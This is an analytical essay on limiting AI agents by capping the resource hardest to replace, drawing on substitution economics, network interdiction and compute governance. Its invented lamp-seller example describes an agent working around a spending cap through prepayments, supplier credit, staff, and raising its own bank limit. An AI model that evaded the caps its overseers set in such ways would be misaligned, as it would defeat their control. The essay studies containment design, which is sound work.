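# Capping the Least Replaceable Resource to Limit an AI Agent

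## Resource caps and the objection that resources convert

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders, running programs or writing to people, with little step-by-step direction. A resource cap is an enforced upper limit on how much of some resource the agent may hold or use. A resource is anything the agent can draw on to get things done, including money, computing power ("compute"), knowledge, machines, permissions and other people's trust. A cap is meant to limit what the agent can do even if its goals are mistaken or unknown. The standard objection is that resources convert into one another, so an agent short of one can use the others to make up the shortfall. One answer is to cap only the resource that the others convert into poorly.

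### Why limit resources

Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its search and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both, if necessary by breaking into computers or robbing banks. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, and that an observer can predict this while knowing almost nothing about the final goals. A modest goal may not prevent an agent from gathering resources. An agent built to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering them to recheck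 its count, as long as checking didn't use up anything it cared about.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the claim into a small mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions. The set of resources *R* it allocates to region *i* determines the set of actions *Aᵢ(R)* it can take there. A second function, *TRᵢ*, takes the resources in the region, the agent's action and the region's state, and returns the resources the agent has afterwards, so an action may use up, preserve or produce resources. They treat technology as another resource, which allows actions that exchange some resources for others. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it chooses the feasible sequence of actions and allocations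 that maximizes this sum.

From this they prove that an agent's indifference to a region does not keep it away. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in region *i* but can find there what the paper calls a cheap lunch, a course of action that returns every resource it borrows and produces new ones, as solar panels repay the energy used to make them. If the new resources allow a better plan elsewhere than any the agent could carry out without outside resources, then every optimal strategy includes some resource-producing action in that region. A further theorem extends the result to an agent that cares about the region a little, provided the gain elsewhere outweighs the most it could lose there. The proofs assume an agent that always finds the best strategy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the results may have little bearing on what a real, limited algorithm would find.

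The generality of the argument also makes a cap attractive, because whoever sets one doesn't first need to find out the agent's goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, concludes that control over an agent's resources gives leverage over what the agent can achieve and, in the end, which actions it chooses. Compute is the clearest example, since an agent needs it to run at all and can use more of it to run larger swarms with more reasoning steps and more memory.

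*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats money, energy and compute as all-purpose resources, with the caveat that calling them useful for *any* end takes quite a bit of idealisation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further and rejects the arguments that agents will cause a catastrophe because such resources are useful to them. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer rob banks to get it, and very few seek control over all humanity, partly because the prospect does not appeal to them. The case for caps can survive this criticism because it needs only the premise that an agent with fewer resources can do less. The criticism matters more for the objection that an agent can get around a cap by converting other resources. Convertibility is a serious problem mainly when an agent pushes against its limits, and an agent that accepts them will leave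 many ways around them untried.

Bostrom discussed limits on a system's hardware in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "stunting". A summary of the chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lists slow hardware, a smaller memory and restricted data among the ways to stunt a system. It also describes the dilemma Bostrom saw in all of them: too much stunting leaves one more piece of dumb software, while too little lets the system overcome the handicap. For example, developers might restrict a system's data to facts about peptide chemistry, but a sufficiently intelligent system could still infer a great deal from those facts or work things out by reasoning alone. It would then be using reasoning to make up for a shortage of data, which is a small example of one resource converting into another. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the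 same chapter, adds that stunting may only stall a system while a less careful developer builds an unconstrained one, though the notes also allow that a limited system might help people reach a more stable position.

### A mail-order firm on a fixed budget

An invented example shows how far an agent can convert resources by ordinary means. The owner of a mail-order firm puts an AI agent in charge of selling lamps. The agent holds five resources: money in the firm's bank account; compute on rented servers; the trust of some 40,000 past customers; a hired warehouse staff of six; and accounts on the systems of the bank, the suppliers and the couriers. Its plan for the Christmas season would cost $60,000 in November, $45,000 for stock and the rest for advertising. The owner is uneasy about handing over that much and caps the agent's spending at $20,000 a month. The bank declines any payment that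 would exceed the limit.

The agent starts with compute. It reruns its sales forecasts until it has a good idea which lamps will sell, then orders only those. This much smaller stock brings in most of the sales the agent had expected from the large one. The agent also rents its spare server time to a neighbouring firm, which pays the lamp supplier directly in return.

The agent can turn customer trust into money almost as easily. It offers past customers a discount if they pay now for delivery in December, and arranges for the supplier to collect the payments. Strangers would hesitate, but most people who have already had good lamps from the firm do not. Some of them tell friends about the offer, which partly replaces the advertising.

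The owner pays the warehouse wages from a separate account, so the cap does not limit the agent's use of staff. The agent has them repair returned lamps, which go back on sale. The warehouse manager, who also wants a good season, puts an order on her own credit card and claims the money back in the new year.

The system accounts may be worth more than the other three together. One supplier gives the firm sixty days' credit through its website, so the agent can receive $30,000 of lamps in late November and pay half in December and half in January, staying within the cap both months. An account on an online marketplace lets it list other sellers' lamps for a commission without buying any. If its bank login lets it change spending limits, it can raise its own.

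Apart from that last step, none of this breaks the cap as the bank enforces it. Each conversion loses some value (forecasts go wrong, the supplier charges for credit, the discount reduces the margin), but together they may let the agent do most of what the owner meant to prevent. A resource is convertible when it can make up for a limit on another. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" helps explain why a capable agent would exploit this. It holds that a rational system divides its resources among its parts until one more unit would add the same value in each. He had the subsystems of a single machine in mind, but much the same reasoning applies to the lamp seller. Once the cap is in place, another dollar is worth far more to the agent than another hour of server time, so it gains by shifting effort towards whatever brings in or saves dollars.

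The conversion of money into other resources already concerns people who build safeguards for real agents. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) list compute, credentials, accounts, services and other agents among the things that agents acquire. They point out that the usual payment and budget checks can confirm that a purchase was in order without settling whether the agent may use what it bought. They propose a separate authorisation step between delivery and use. In their tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. This is evidence that the rules work as designed, but it doesn't show how they would perform in a live business. For the lamp firm, this means that a spending limit controls the size of a purchase but does little to control the powers that come with it.

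Bostrom's 2012 paper makes a much stronger version of the same claim. He wrote that with mature technology, basic resources such as time, space, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. If that were true of today's agents, capping any single manufactured thing would be futile, because the agent could make it from raw materials. But he added that an agent without the technology to turn generic resources into useful infrastructure may often find that gathering more of them isn't worth the effort. How well resources convert therefore depends on the technology an agent can use, which is the basis for answering the objection.

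### Capping only what converts poorly

Someone who favours caps can accept the lamp example and still reply that the owner capped the wrong resource. Money is close to the worst choice, because nearly every other resource can be traded for it. A better choice would be the resource that the others convert into poorly. The agent could then have as much of the others as it liked, because they would do little to make up for the shortage.

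The opposite approach is to cap everything. The forum post *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* raised the idea of instructing an AI never to take more than a set amount of each of several thousand kinds of resource. This would block many more workarounds than a single cap, but someone would have to define a limit for each resource and measure the agent against it. Such a restricted agent might also be of little use, which is the "too much" side of Bostrom's dilemma. A single cap requires measuring only one resource and leaves the agent free to be useful elsewhere, but its success depends entirely on choosing the right resource.

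Choosing the right resource to cap requires distinguishing two ways around a cap, which the lamp example did not separate. Acquisition means turning other resources into more of the capped one, by buying, renting, making or taking it. The agent did this when it had customers pay in advance and when it used the supplier's credit. Substitution in use means doing the same job with less of the capped resource and more of something else, as when better forecasts let a small stock do the work of a large one. Omohundro similarly distinguished drives to acquire resources from drives to use them efficiently. He noted that an agent needs to discover an efficiency improvement only once to benefit from it for as long as it runs, which matters for any cap.

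Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can represent both routes, although they did not build it to study caps. The function *TRᵢ* covers acquisition, since it determines what resources an action yields. If some action turns server time into money, a shortage of money need not last. Substitution in use is covered by *Aᵢ(R)*, the set of actions available with resources *R*. If two different sets of resources both allow an action that sells the same number of lamps, an agent that lacks one set can use the other.

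The two routes also appear in advice on designing agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends that an agent near the end of its budget simplify its approach, reduce the quality of its work or negotiate for more resources, where an ordinary program would just fail. Negotiating is acquisition, and simplifying can be substitution in use if the simpler method does the job as well. The budget limits the result only when quality falls.

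An agent can get round a real cap by acquiring more of the resource, because the cap covers only what the enforcer can see. The bank sees payments from one account, but not the warehouse manager's credit card or the neighbour's payment to the supplier. A perfectly enforced cap would cover every unit the agent acquired, wherever it came from. A cap is easier to enforce on a resource that is hard to acquire, because there are fewer places an unseen supply could come from.

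A cap on a resource does little to limit an agent unless the resource is both hard to acquire and hard to do without. Such a resource is called a chokepoint. The lamp firm's good name is hard to acquire, because money can't buy ten years of satisfied customers by December, but the agent can do without it by selling through a marketplace that shoppers already trust. The agent can't run without ordinary server time, but many companies rent it out by the hour, so a cap on the firm's own servers would hold only until the agent opened an account elsewhere. How tightly a cap on a chokepoint limits the outcome depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another in a task. Criteria for finding a chokepoint need to cover both acquisition and substitution.

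The three main candidates are advanced chips, physical action and privileged access. Advanced chips are the specialised processors that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models, and an agent without a chip factory has to get them from someone else, even if it has plenty of money. Physical action means moving or changing things in the world, through the agent's own machines or through people who act for it. The lamp seller needs it every time a parcel leaves the warehouse. Privileged access covers the permissions, accounts and keys that let their holder do what ordinary users cannot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting this access to the minimum an agent needs for its current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more.

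## When a cap on one resource limits what an agent can do

A chokepoint has to be hard to acquire and hard to do without, and both are matters of degree. Even an agent's least replaceable resource may be fairly easy to replace, so capping it may not limit what the agent can do. Economists have a formula that shows how hard a resource must be to replace for a cap on it to be effective.

### Replacing the capped resource with other things

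The formula has two inputs: the capped resource, and everything else the agent holds, treated as a single quantity. It raises each input to some power, takes a weighted average of the two results, and then reverses the power to get back to ordinary units. The power depends on how easily one input replaces the other. In symbols,

Y = (a(Bx)^ρ + (1−a)z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Y is the agent's output at some task, x is the amount of the capped resource, and z is everything else. B is the efficiency of the capped resource, or how much work each unit does. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the task relies on the capped resource, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, because σ stays the same whatever mix of inputs the agent uses.

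σ measures how strongly the agent substitutes other resources for the capped one when their relative price changes. Suppose the capped resource doubles in price relative to the others, and the agent wants the same output at the lowest cost. It will multiply z/x, the ratio of other resources to the capped one, by 2^σ. That is a factor of 4 at σ = 2 and about 1.4 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0 the ratio doesn't change, because the task needs the two in fixed proportions, as a lamp needs one base and one shade.

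When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(a/(Bx) + (1−a)/z), which describes a job with two stages whose times add up. For example, a firm might handle one order at a time, with each order taking 0.3 hours of packing by a single worker and 0.7 hours of computer work. Ten times as many computers would cut the computer work to 0.07 hours, and a hundred times as many would cut it to 0.007. The packing would still take 0.3 hours, so no number of computers would let the firm fill more than 3.33 orders an hour.

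Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an expression of this form in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to study how far AI systems could speed up the research that produces their successors. They consider two processes that are both necessary for training a model, where the total compute is the sum of what each process uses. Once one process is far more efficient than the other, improving it further has almost no effect on the total.

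The same thing happens at every value of σ below 1. There ρ is negative, so z^ρ shrinks towards zero as z grows. The second term in the brackets can vanish but can't go below zero, so the sum always stays above a(Bx)^ρ. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ, which is also negative, reverses the inequality:

Y < a^(1/ρ) · B · x.

The right-hand side is an upper limit on output. It doesn't contain z, so the agent can't raise that limit by gathering more resources other than the capped one.

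When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so z^ρ and output both grow without limit as z grows. Even with none of the capped resource, the agent could still produce (1−a)^(1/ρ)·z. The formula is undefined at σ = 1 because it would require dividing by zero, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is Y = (Bx)^a · z^(1−a). In that case the agent needs some of the capped resource to produce anything, but with any fixed positive amount of it, output still grows without limit as z grows.

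The table gives the agent's output for a = 0.3, B = 1 and x = 1. Output is 1 in every row when z = 1, so the other columns show what the agent gains by adding other resources while the cap stays fixed.

| σ | Output at z = 10 | Output at z = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 13.5 | 123 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 25 | none |
| 2 | 6.3 | 53 | none |

In the bottom row, a cap barely limits the agent. Taking away the resource entirely would reduce the agent's output at z = 100 only from 53 to 49.

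Other economists have found the same ceiling in models where the scarce input is human work. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the elasticity between tasks across the whole economy is below 1, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves a version for AI research. In his model, AI systems can do a share α of the research tasks and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power for the automated tasks, research output can't exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is the stock of human researchers. This is the ceiling above, with the weight a written in terms of the share of tasks that only people can do. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is four times what the researchers could produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and a hundred times if it can do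 nine-tenths of them.

### Whether the ceiling is low enough

Tadepalli's example shows why a σ below 1 isn't enough. A hundredfold increase is a mathematical limit, but it would hardly reassure someone hoping that a shortage of researchers will hold AI research back.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, plots a case where the capped resource is compute and the other input is AI labour. With ρ at −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83) and equal weights on the two inputs, output rises slowly towards a ceiling of about 32 times its starting level. By the same formula, a hundred times as much labour yields only six times the output, and getting halfway to the ceiling takes about 14,000 times as much labour. If an agent can't multiply its other resources that much, the cap may hold its output well below the ceiling. But the limit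 then comes partly from the agent's shortage of those other resources, and it weakens as the agent gains more of them.

A cap designed to work whatever else the agent holds has to meet an absolute standard. Suppose that output above some level T would be dangerous. The ceiling stays at or below T only if

x ≤ T / (a^(1/ρ) · B).

If even the least replaceable resource has a σ of 1 or more, no cap above zero on it meets this condition. If its σ is above 1, a cap of zero does not meet it either.

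When σ is below 1 but close to it, a cap can meet the condition in principle, but it also sharply reduces an ordinary agent's output. Take T = 2 with the same weight and efficiency as before. At σ = 0.5, the cap has to be 0.6. An agent with unlimited other resources then can't produce more than 2, while an ordinary agent with z = 1 still produces 83% of what it would have produced with x = 1. At σ = 0.8, the cap has to be about 0.016, and the ordinary agent's output falls to 18%. This illustrates Bostrom's stunting dilemma, because a cap tight enough to restrain an agent with vast holdings also severely limits an ordinary one unless the capped resource is truly hard to replace.

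Efficiency enters the formula only through the product Bx, so doubling B helps the agent exactly as much as doubling its allowance. If B doubles, the enforcer has to halve the cap to keep the ceiling where it was. Better software raises B for chips because it gets more work out of each one. An agent may also be able to raise B itself, using uncapped resources.

The ceiling also depends on how the task behaves when z is far larger than x, and ordinary data rarely cover such mixtures. For AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to data from four AI companies and got very different values of σ. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the form of the function is obvious, since it depends on how human and AI researchers differ, which nobody understands well. The formula is therefore more useful for showing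 what would have to be true for a cap to work than for predicting a particular agent's output.

### Buying more of the capped resource

So far x has stayed fixed while the agent gathered other things. If the agent can exchange those things for more of x, through a seller or lender the enforcer can't see, it is in a much better position, even when it loses much of their value in the exchange.

The cap seemed to work well in the table's case with σ = 0.5, x = 1 and z = 100, where output is 3.26, close to the ceiling of 3.33. If the agent can trade other resources for the capped one at ten to one, its best plan is to give up about 64 of its 100 units for 6.4 units of the capped resource, which leaves it with roughly 7.4 of x and 36 of z. Its output is then about 16.7, five times what the cap allowed.

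Worse exchange rates weaken this effect, but slowly. At a hundred to one, the agent still reaches 5.0, well above the supposed ceiling. At a thousand to one, it reaches 3.34, and the cap more or less holds. The agent gains from a small trade at any rate better than about 4,300 to one. It would accept such poor rates because of the cap itself. With a hundred units of everything else and one unit of x, it has almost no use for the last units of everything else and a great deal of use for a little more x. Omohundro's balance principle describes the same pressure.

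A rate of a thousand to one isn't safe either if the agent can keep growing. The formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles the output. An agent that can buy x at a fixed price can expand both inputs together, so its output has no ceiling. With z = 10,000 and a rate of a thousand to one, its output is about 33, ten times the limit the cap was supposed to impose.

A cap holds against a rich agent only if the enforcer sees and counts every unit, the price climbs steeply as the agent buys more, or the supply runs out. A high price alone is not enough. The lamp firm's reputation nearly meets the last condition. Server time is the opposite case, since the hundredth hour costs about the same as the first.

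### Closing every route

The formula combines all the agent's other resources into one quantity, which hides the separate ways the agent might use them. A network running from the agent's holdings to some outcome can show these separately. Each link is a way of turning one thing into another, such as paying a supplier or persuading a customer, and has a capacity, the most that can pass along it. A cap narrows or closes one or more links. It prevents the outcome only if it closes at least one link on every route from the holdings to the outcome.

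Mathematicians call such a set of links a cut, and the one with the smallest total capacity is the minimum cut. Schrijver's *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems* (2002) traces the idea to a secret report that T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross wrote for the US Air Force in 1955 on how to interrupt rail traffic from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. They drew the railways as a network with 105 links, estimated the capacity of each, and found a way to send 163,000 tons through it. They also found a cut with a capacity of exactly 163,000 tons, which they labelled "the bottleneck". Since no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, this proved that the flow was the largest possible and the cut was the smallest.

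Harris and Ross also criticised specialists of the time for studying railways as a collection of separate through lines. An air force could cut every through line and still leave "alternative routings" made up of the surviving sections. The owner of the lamp firm made a similar mistake. The bank limit restricted only what the agent could pay the supplier from the firm's account, and the agent could still get the same lamps with money from customers who prepaid, the neighbour, or the warehouse manager's credit card.

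A better cap would have limited the agent's stock of lamps, however it paid for them. In network terms, this closes a junction instead of one of the links into it. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, note that the standard model needs only simple changes to allow for this. The agent could still use the marketplace, where it earns commission on other sellers' lamps without buying any, so a cut has to include that link too.

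Harris and Ross's question grew into a field called network interdiction, which studies how to use a limited budget to close links so that an adversary can move as little as possible. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) reviews its methods. The field's simplest result applies when an enforcer can reduce the capacity of links gradually, and each unit of budget removes one unit of capacity from any link. According to *On the Robustness of Distributed Computing Networks* (2019), the enforcer should then use its whole budget on a minimum cut, which lowers the maximum flow by one unit per unit of budget until nothing gets through. Under these conditions, removing 60,000 tons of capacity from Harris and Ross's bottleneck would have left 103,000. This gradual case is the closest match to a resource cap, which usually reduces an agent's supply without ending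 it.

The problem is harder when the enforcer can only close links completely and some links cost more to close than others. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2015) point out in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction* that an enforcer who can afford to close a whole cut should do so. If it can't afford any whole cut, the cheapest cuts may be unrelated to the best way to spend the money.

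For example, suppose ten small suppliers each send the lamp firm 1,000 lamps, and two couriers deliver them to customers, one carrying 9,000 and the other 1,000. Closing a supplier takes 1 unit of the enforcer's budget. Closing the large courier takes 5 units and closing the small one takes 20, perhaps because it operates abroad. Stopping every lamp would therefore take 10 units at the suppliers and 25 at the couriers. But an enforcer with only 5 units would stop half the lamps by closing suppliers and nine-tenths by closing the large courier. The best chokepoint for a complete cap is therefore not always the best one for a partial cap.

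Finding the best partial closure is computationally hard in general, and Royset and Wood describe it as difficult to solve in practice even when every link takes the same resources to close. All these methods also need a full map of the network. Someone who caps an AI agent doesn't have one, and the agent may find links that nobody has mapped.

The network picture is also cruder than the formula. In a simple flow network, whatever enters a link comes out in the same amount, and alternative routes to the same place are perfect substitutes. An agent loses value when it converts one resource into another, and its alternatives are often worse than the original. The network is useful for checking that no route has been overlooked, while σ and the exchange rate describe how much a remaining route is worth.

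### Harms that need only a little of the resource

Even a cap that passes all these tests limits only the amount of output. With a ceiling of 3.33, an agent can still cause a harm that takes 0.1 units of output. Lowering the ceiling to 0.1 would require a cap of 0.03 at σ = 0.5, and an ordinary agent with z = 1 would then produce about 9% of what it could with x = 1. The cap therefore either fails to prevent harms that need this little output or almost bans ordinary use.

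Many harms require equally few resources. The lamp agent could send its customers' addresses to a stranger using almost no resources, and it could deliver something dangerous in a single parcel. By contrast, flooding the country with counterfeit lamps would require a lot of stock, staff and transport, so a cap on a chokepoint could prevent it.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect that causing damage will often take little of the capped resource. He describes an economy as a chain of necessary tasks. These weak links delay the gains from AI, since producing more means strengthening nearly all of them, but they may bring the risks forward, because breaking one link can do great damage. His examples are someone misusing an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In terms of the formula, tasks substitute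 poorly for one another when an agent is building, because it needs every link and a shortage of one holds back the rest. Targets substitute well for one another when it is attacking, because it can choose whichever link is easiest to break. A resource that is a chokepoint for building something may therefore not be one for wrecking it.

*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the CES formula is static, meaning it relates the inputs of one period to the output of the same period. If x is a monthly allowance of machine-hours, the ceiling of 3.33 applies to each month, and the agent can produce up to 40 over a year. A monthly cap can stop a harm that has to happen quickly, such as overwhelming a hospital's phone lines in an afternoon. If the harm can build up over time, as a stockpile can, the cap only delays it, though the delay may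 be long enough for someone to notice.

### Different harms have different chokepoints

The value of σ depends on the task, so the same two resources can be close substitutes in one task and unable to replace each other in another. Good sales forecasts let the lamp agent sell almost as many lamps with a much smaller stock, but forecasts cannot replace the resources needed to deliver a parcel to a customer.

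Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help an AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect economic output. They think narrow abilities might accelerate while broad ones do not, for example if a shortage of data held back only the broad ones. If that is right, capping an agent's access to new data could limit it in most practical work but leave it almost as good as before at making AI systems more efficient. An enforcer who measured σ on practical work and assumed the same value for work on AI efficiency would then badly overestimate how much the cap limits that work.

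The minimum cut depends on which harm the cap is meant to prevent, because each harm is a different destination in the network. Suppose the lamp firm's owner worries that the agent will flood the market with faulty lamps, leak the customer database, or empty the bank account. A cap on parcels would limit the first harm, because faulty lamps can't reach anyone without physical delivery. It wouldn't limit the other two, which require a login but no parcels.

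Capping server time would be a poor way for the owner to prevent all three harms, even though the agent needs it for each of them. Server time is easy to rent elsewhere, and leaking a database or moving money takes only seconds of it. A cap tight enough to prevent either would also stop the agent from running the shop.

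## Finding the resource that is hardest to replace

For a cap to work well, an enforcer must be able to hold the agent to it, and the agent must be unable to make up the shortage. The usual argument for choosing compute is mostly about enforcement.

### What makes a cap enforceable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can control compute more easily than data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI, because of four properties. Compute is detectable because large AI systems often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable because an owner can physically keep others away from a chip. It is quantifiable because people can easily measure, report and verify it. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating the design and fabrication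 of chips and the making of the machines that print their circuits.

All four properties help an enforcer find the resource, count it and withhold it. The mechanisms Sastry and colleagues describe include an international register of chips, compulsory reports from cloud providers, and physical limits on how many chips a user can link together. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

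Supply concentration also makes chips harder to acquire. Sastry and colleagues call the supply highly inelastic, meaning output rises little even when buyers offer higher prices. Even a rich agent would therefore struggle to get many more chips, unless it could take over some already in use.

These properties don't determine whether an agent could do the same work with less of the resource. Suppose the lamp firm delivers its parcels in its own van, a model that only one manufacturer makes. The owner can see the van, count it and lock it up, but the agent can book a courier instead. The agent's knowledge of its customers' tastes may be much harder to replace than the van, but nobody can measure that knowledge or take it back.

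Sastry and colleagues separately argue that compute is important for the most capable models, but it matters less in some of their own examples. Better algorithms improve an AI system without more compute. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, with about as much compute and data as earlier researchers had. Some specialised systems also perform impressively with far less compute than the leading general ones. Sastry and colleagues therefore list algorithmic progress and dangerous low-compute models among the limits of their approach. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, so a cap of the kind they describe would never affect an agent that needs only a few rented servers.

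### Measuring whether researchers can replace compute

One way to estimate σ is to observe how buyers respond when relative prices change. Whitfill and Wu did this for AI research, treating research compute and researchers' labor as the two inputs. They wanted to find out whether a shortage of compute would stop AI systems from rapidly improving their successors, which anyone considering a cap on research compute also needs to know.

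They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of renting compute and the amount of compute used for research. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption,

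ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Because the equation uses logarithms, σ is the slope of a straight line through the data. Whitfill and Wu let the constant differ between companies, in case some were simply more productive than others.

This version gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, researchers and compute would be strong substitutes, and a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

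The other version starts from the idea that researchers need experiments, and that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest models. As those models grow, the same amount of compute pays for fewer such experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K in the production formula with

E = x · K/T,

where T is the compute the company uses to train its models and x measures how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. This change adds T to the equation they fitted, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

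Both results come from the same shift in the companies' research spending, in which the share going to wages fell and the share going to compute rose. Over the same period, the price of a single computing operation fell steeply relative to wages. When buyers spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets cheaper, they are using it in place of other things. But the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest models rose faster than wages, because the models were growing so quickly, and buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets more expensive are finding it hard to do without. Whether compute looks replaceable therefore depends on whether researchers need operations or large experiments.

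Whitfill and Wu see points in favour of each version. The raw-compute version has better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, adding T to the equation should not have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to about zero.

The frontier-experiments version also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments is the same throughout their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would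 not affect σ, but when estimates for one company in one year differ this much, there is little reason to trust that the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

The raw-compute estimate of σ also varied when Whitfill and Wu changed the sample or the method. It fell to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onward, and was 2.30 using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. A different way of calculating compute prices gave 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means output would have a ceiling. With σ at 0.89 and the weight of 0.3 used earlier, though, that ceiling would be about 23,000 times the starting level. The frontier-experiments estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

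If the raw-compute version is right, capping research compute would slow an agent that does AI research, but the agent could keep making progress by adding labour, for example by running more copies of itself on compute outside the cap. If the frontier-experiments version is right, extra labour would soon stop helping, and the cap would be close to ideal.

Even then, the irreplaceable resource would be large experiments, which are not quite the same as compute. An agent that learned to predict more from small experiments would raise x, which has the same effect as a larger allowance. E also depends only on the ratio of research compute to training compute, so a cap that halved both would leave the number of experiments unchanged. The agent would have smaller models but, in this version, could keep improving its algorithms as fast as before.

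The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems contributed nothing before 2025, and dropping 2024 made little difference to their results. A company with a fixed stock of chips and a thousand times as much labour would be far outside the range of their data.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They say it is still unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows as training runs get larger, which is where the two versions differ. They count compute shortages among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration in AI. In their own calculation, they avoid choosing a value of σ and ask only how much a small improvement in AI capabilities adds to research effort at present. That may be enough to tell whether progress is speeding up now, but not to predict what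 a tight cap would do.

They propose several ways to find out. AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, which would be expensive. The experiment would be cheaper with AI labour in place of human labour. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both, which would be cheaper still.

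The answers to that survey might not help much with a cap. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. The difference becomes obvious only with a roughly hundredfold increase, which would multiply output by about 2 if σ is 0.5 and by about 30 if σ is 2. No manager has experience of an increase that large.

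### The ball-bearing raids of 1943

Other evidence comes from cases where someone cut off a supposedly irreplaceable resource. During the Second World War, American planners looked for goods that many parts of German war production needed. They expected a shortage of a key component to spread from factory to factory until production collapsed. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) traces this approach to the economist Wassily Leontief's work on how industries supply one another. Ball bearings, which let the moving parts of engines and other machines turn smoothly, seemed an ideal target. Plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's ball bearings.

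After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey used German records and interviews to study the results. Its 1945 summary, which Air University Press reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), agreed with the planners that bearings were indispensable. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and by September its production had fallen to 35% of its earlier level. In a second large raid on 14 October, the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers, and another 138 were damaged. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

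During this time the Germans appointed an official with unlimited priority to requisition workers and materials, and they began to spread production over more sites. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machines inside them, which made repairs easier. Manufacturers drew on substantial stocks and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing wherever they could. Germany also imported about a tenth of its bearings from neutral Sweden, though these imports aren't in the survey's summary. Bearing production had returned to its old level by the autumn of 1944 despite further raids. The survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

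Shortages may still have mattered in particular places. One witness in EUCMH's *The Effects of Allied Bombing of Germany* (2022), a collection of post-war testimony on a military-history website, said that a lack of fuel and ball bearings held up the development of jet aircraft.

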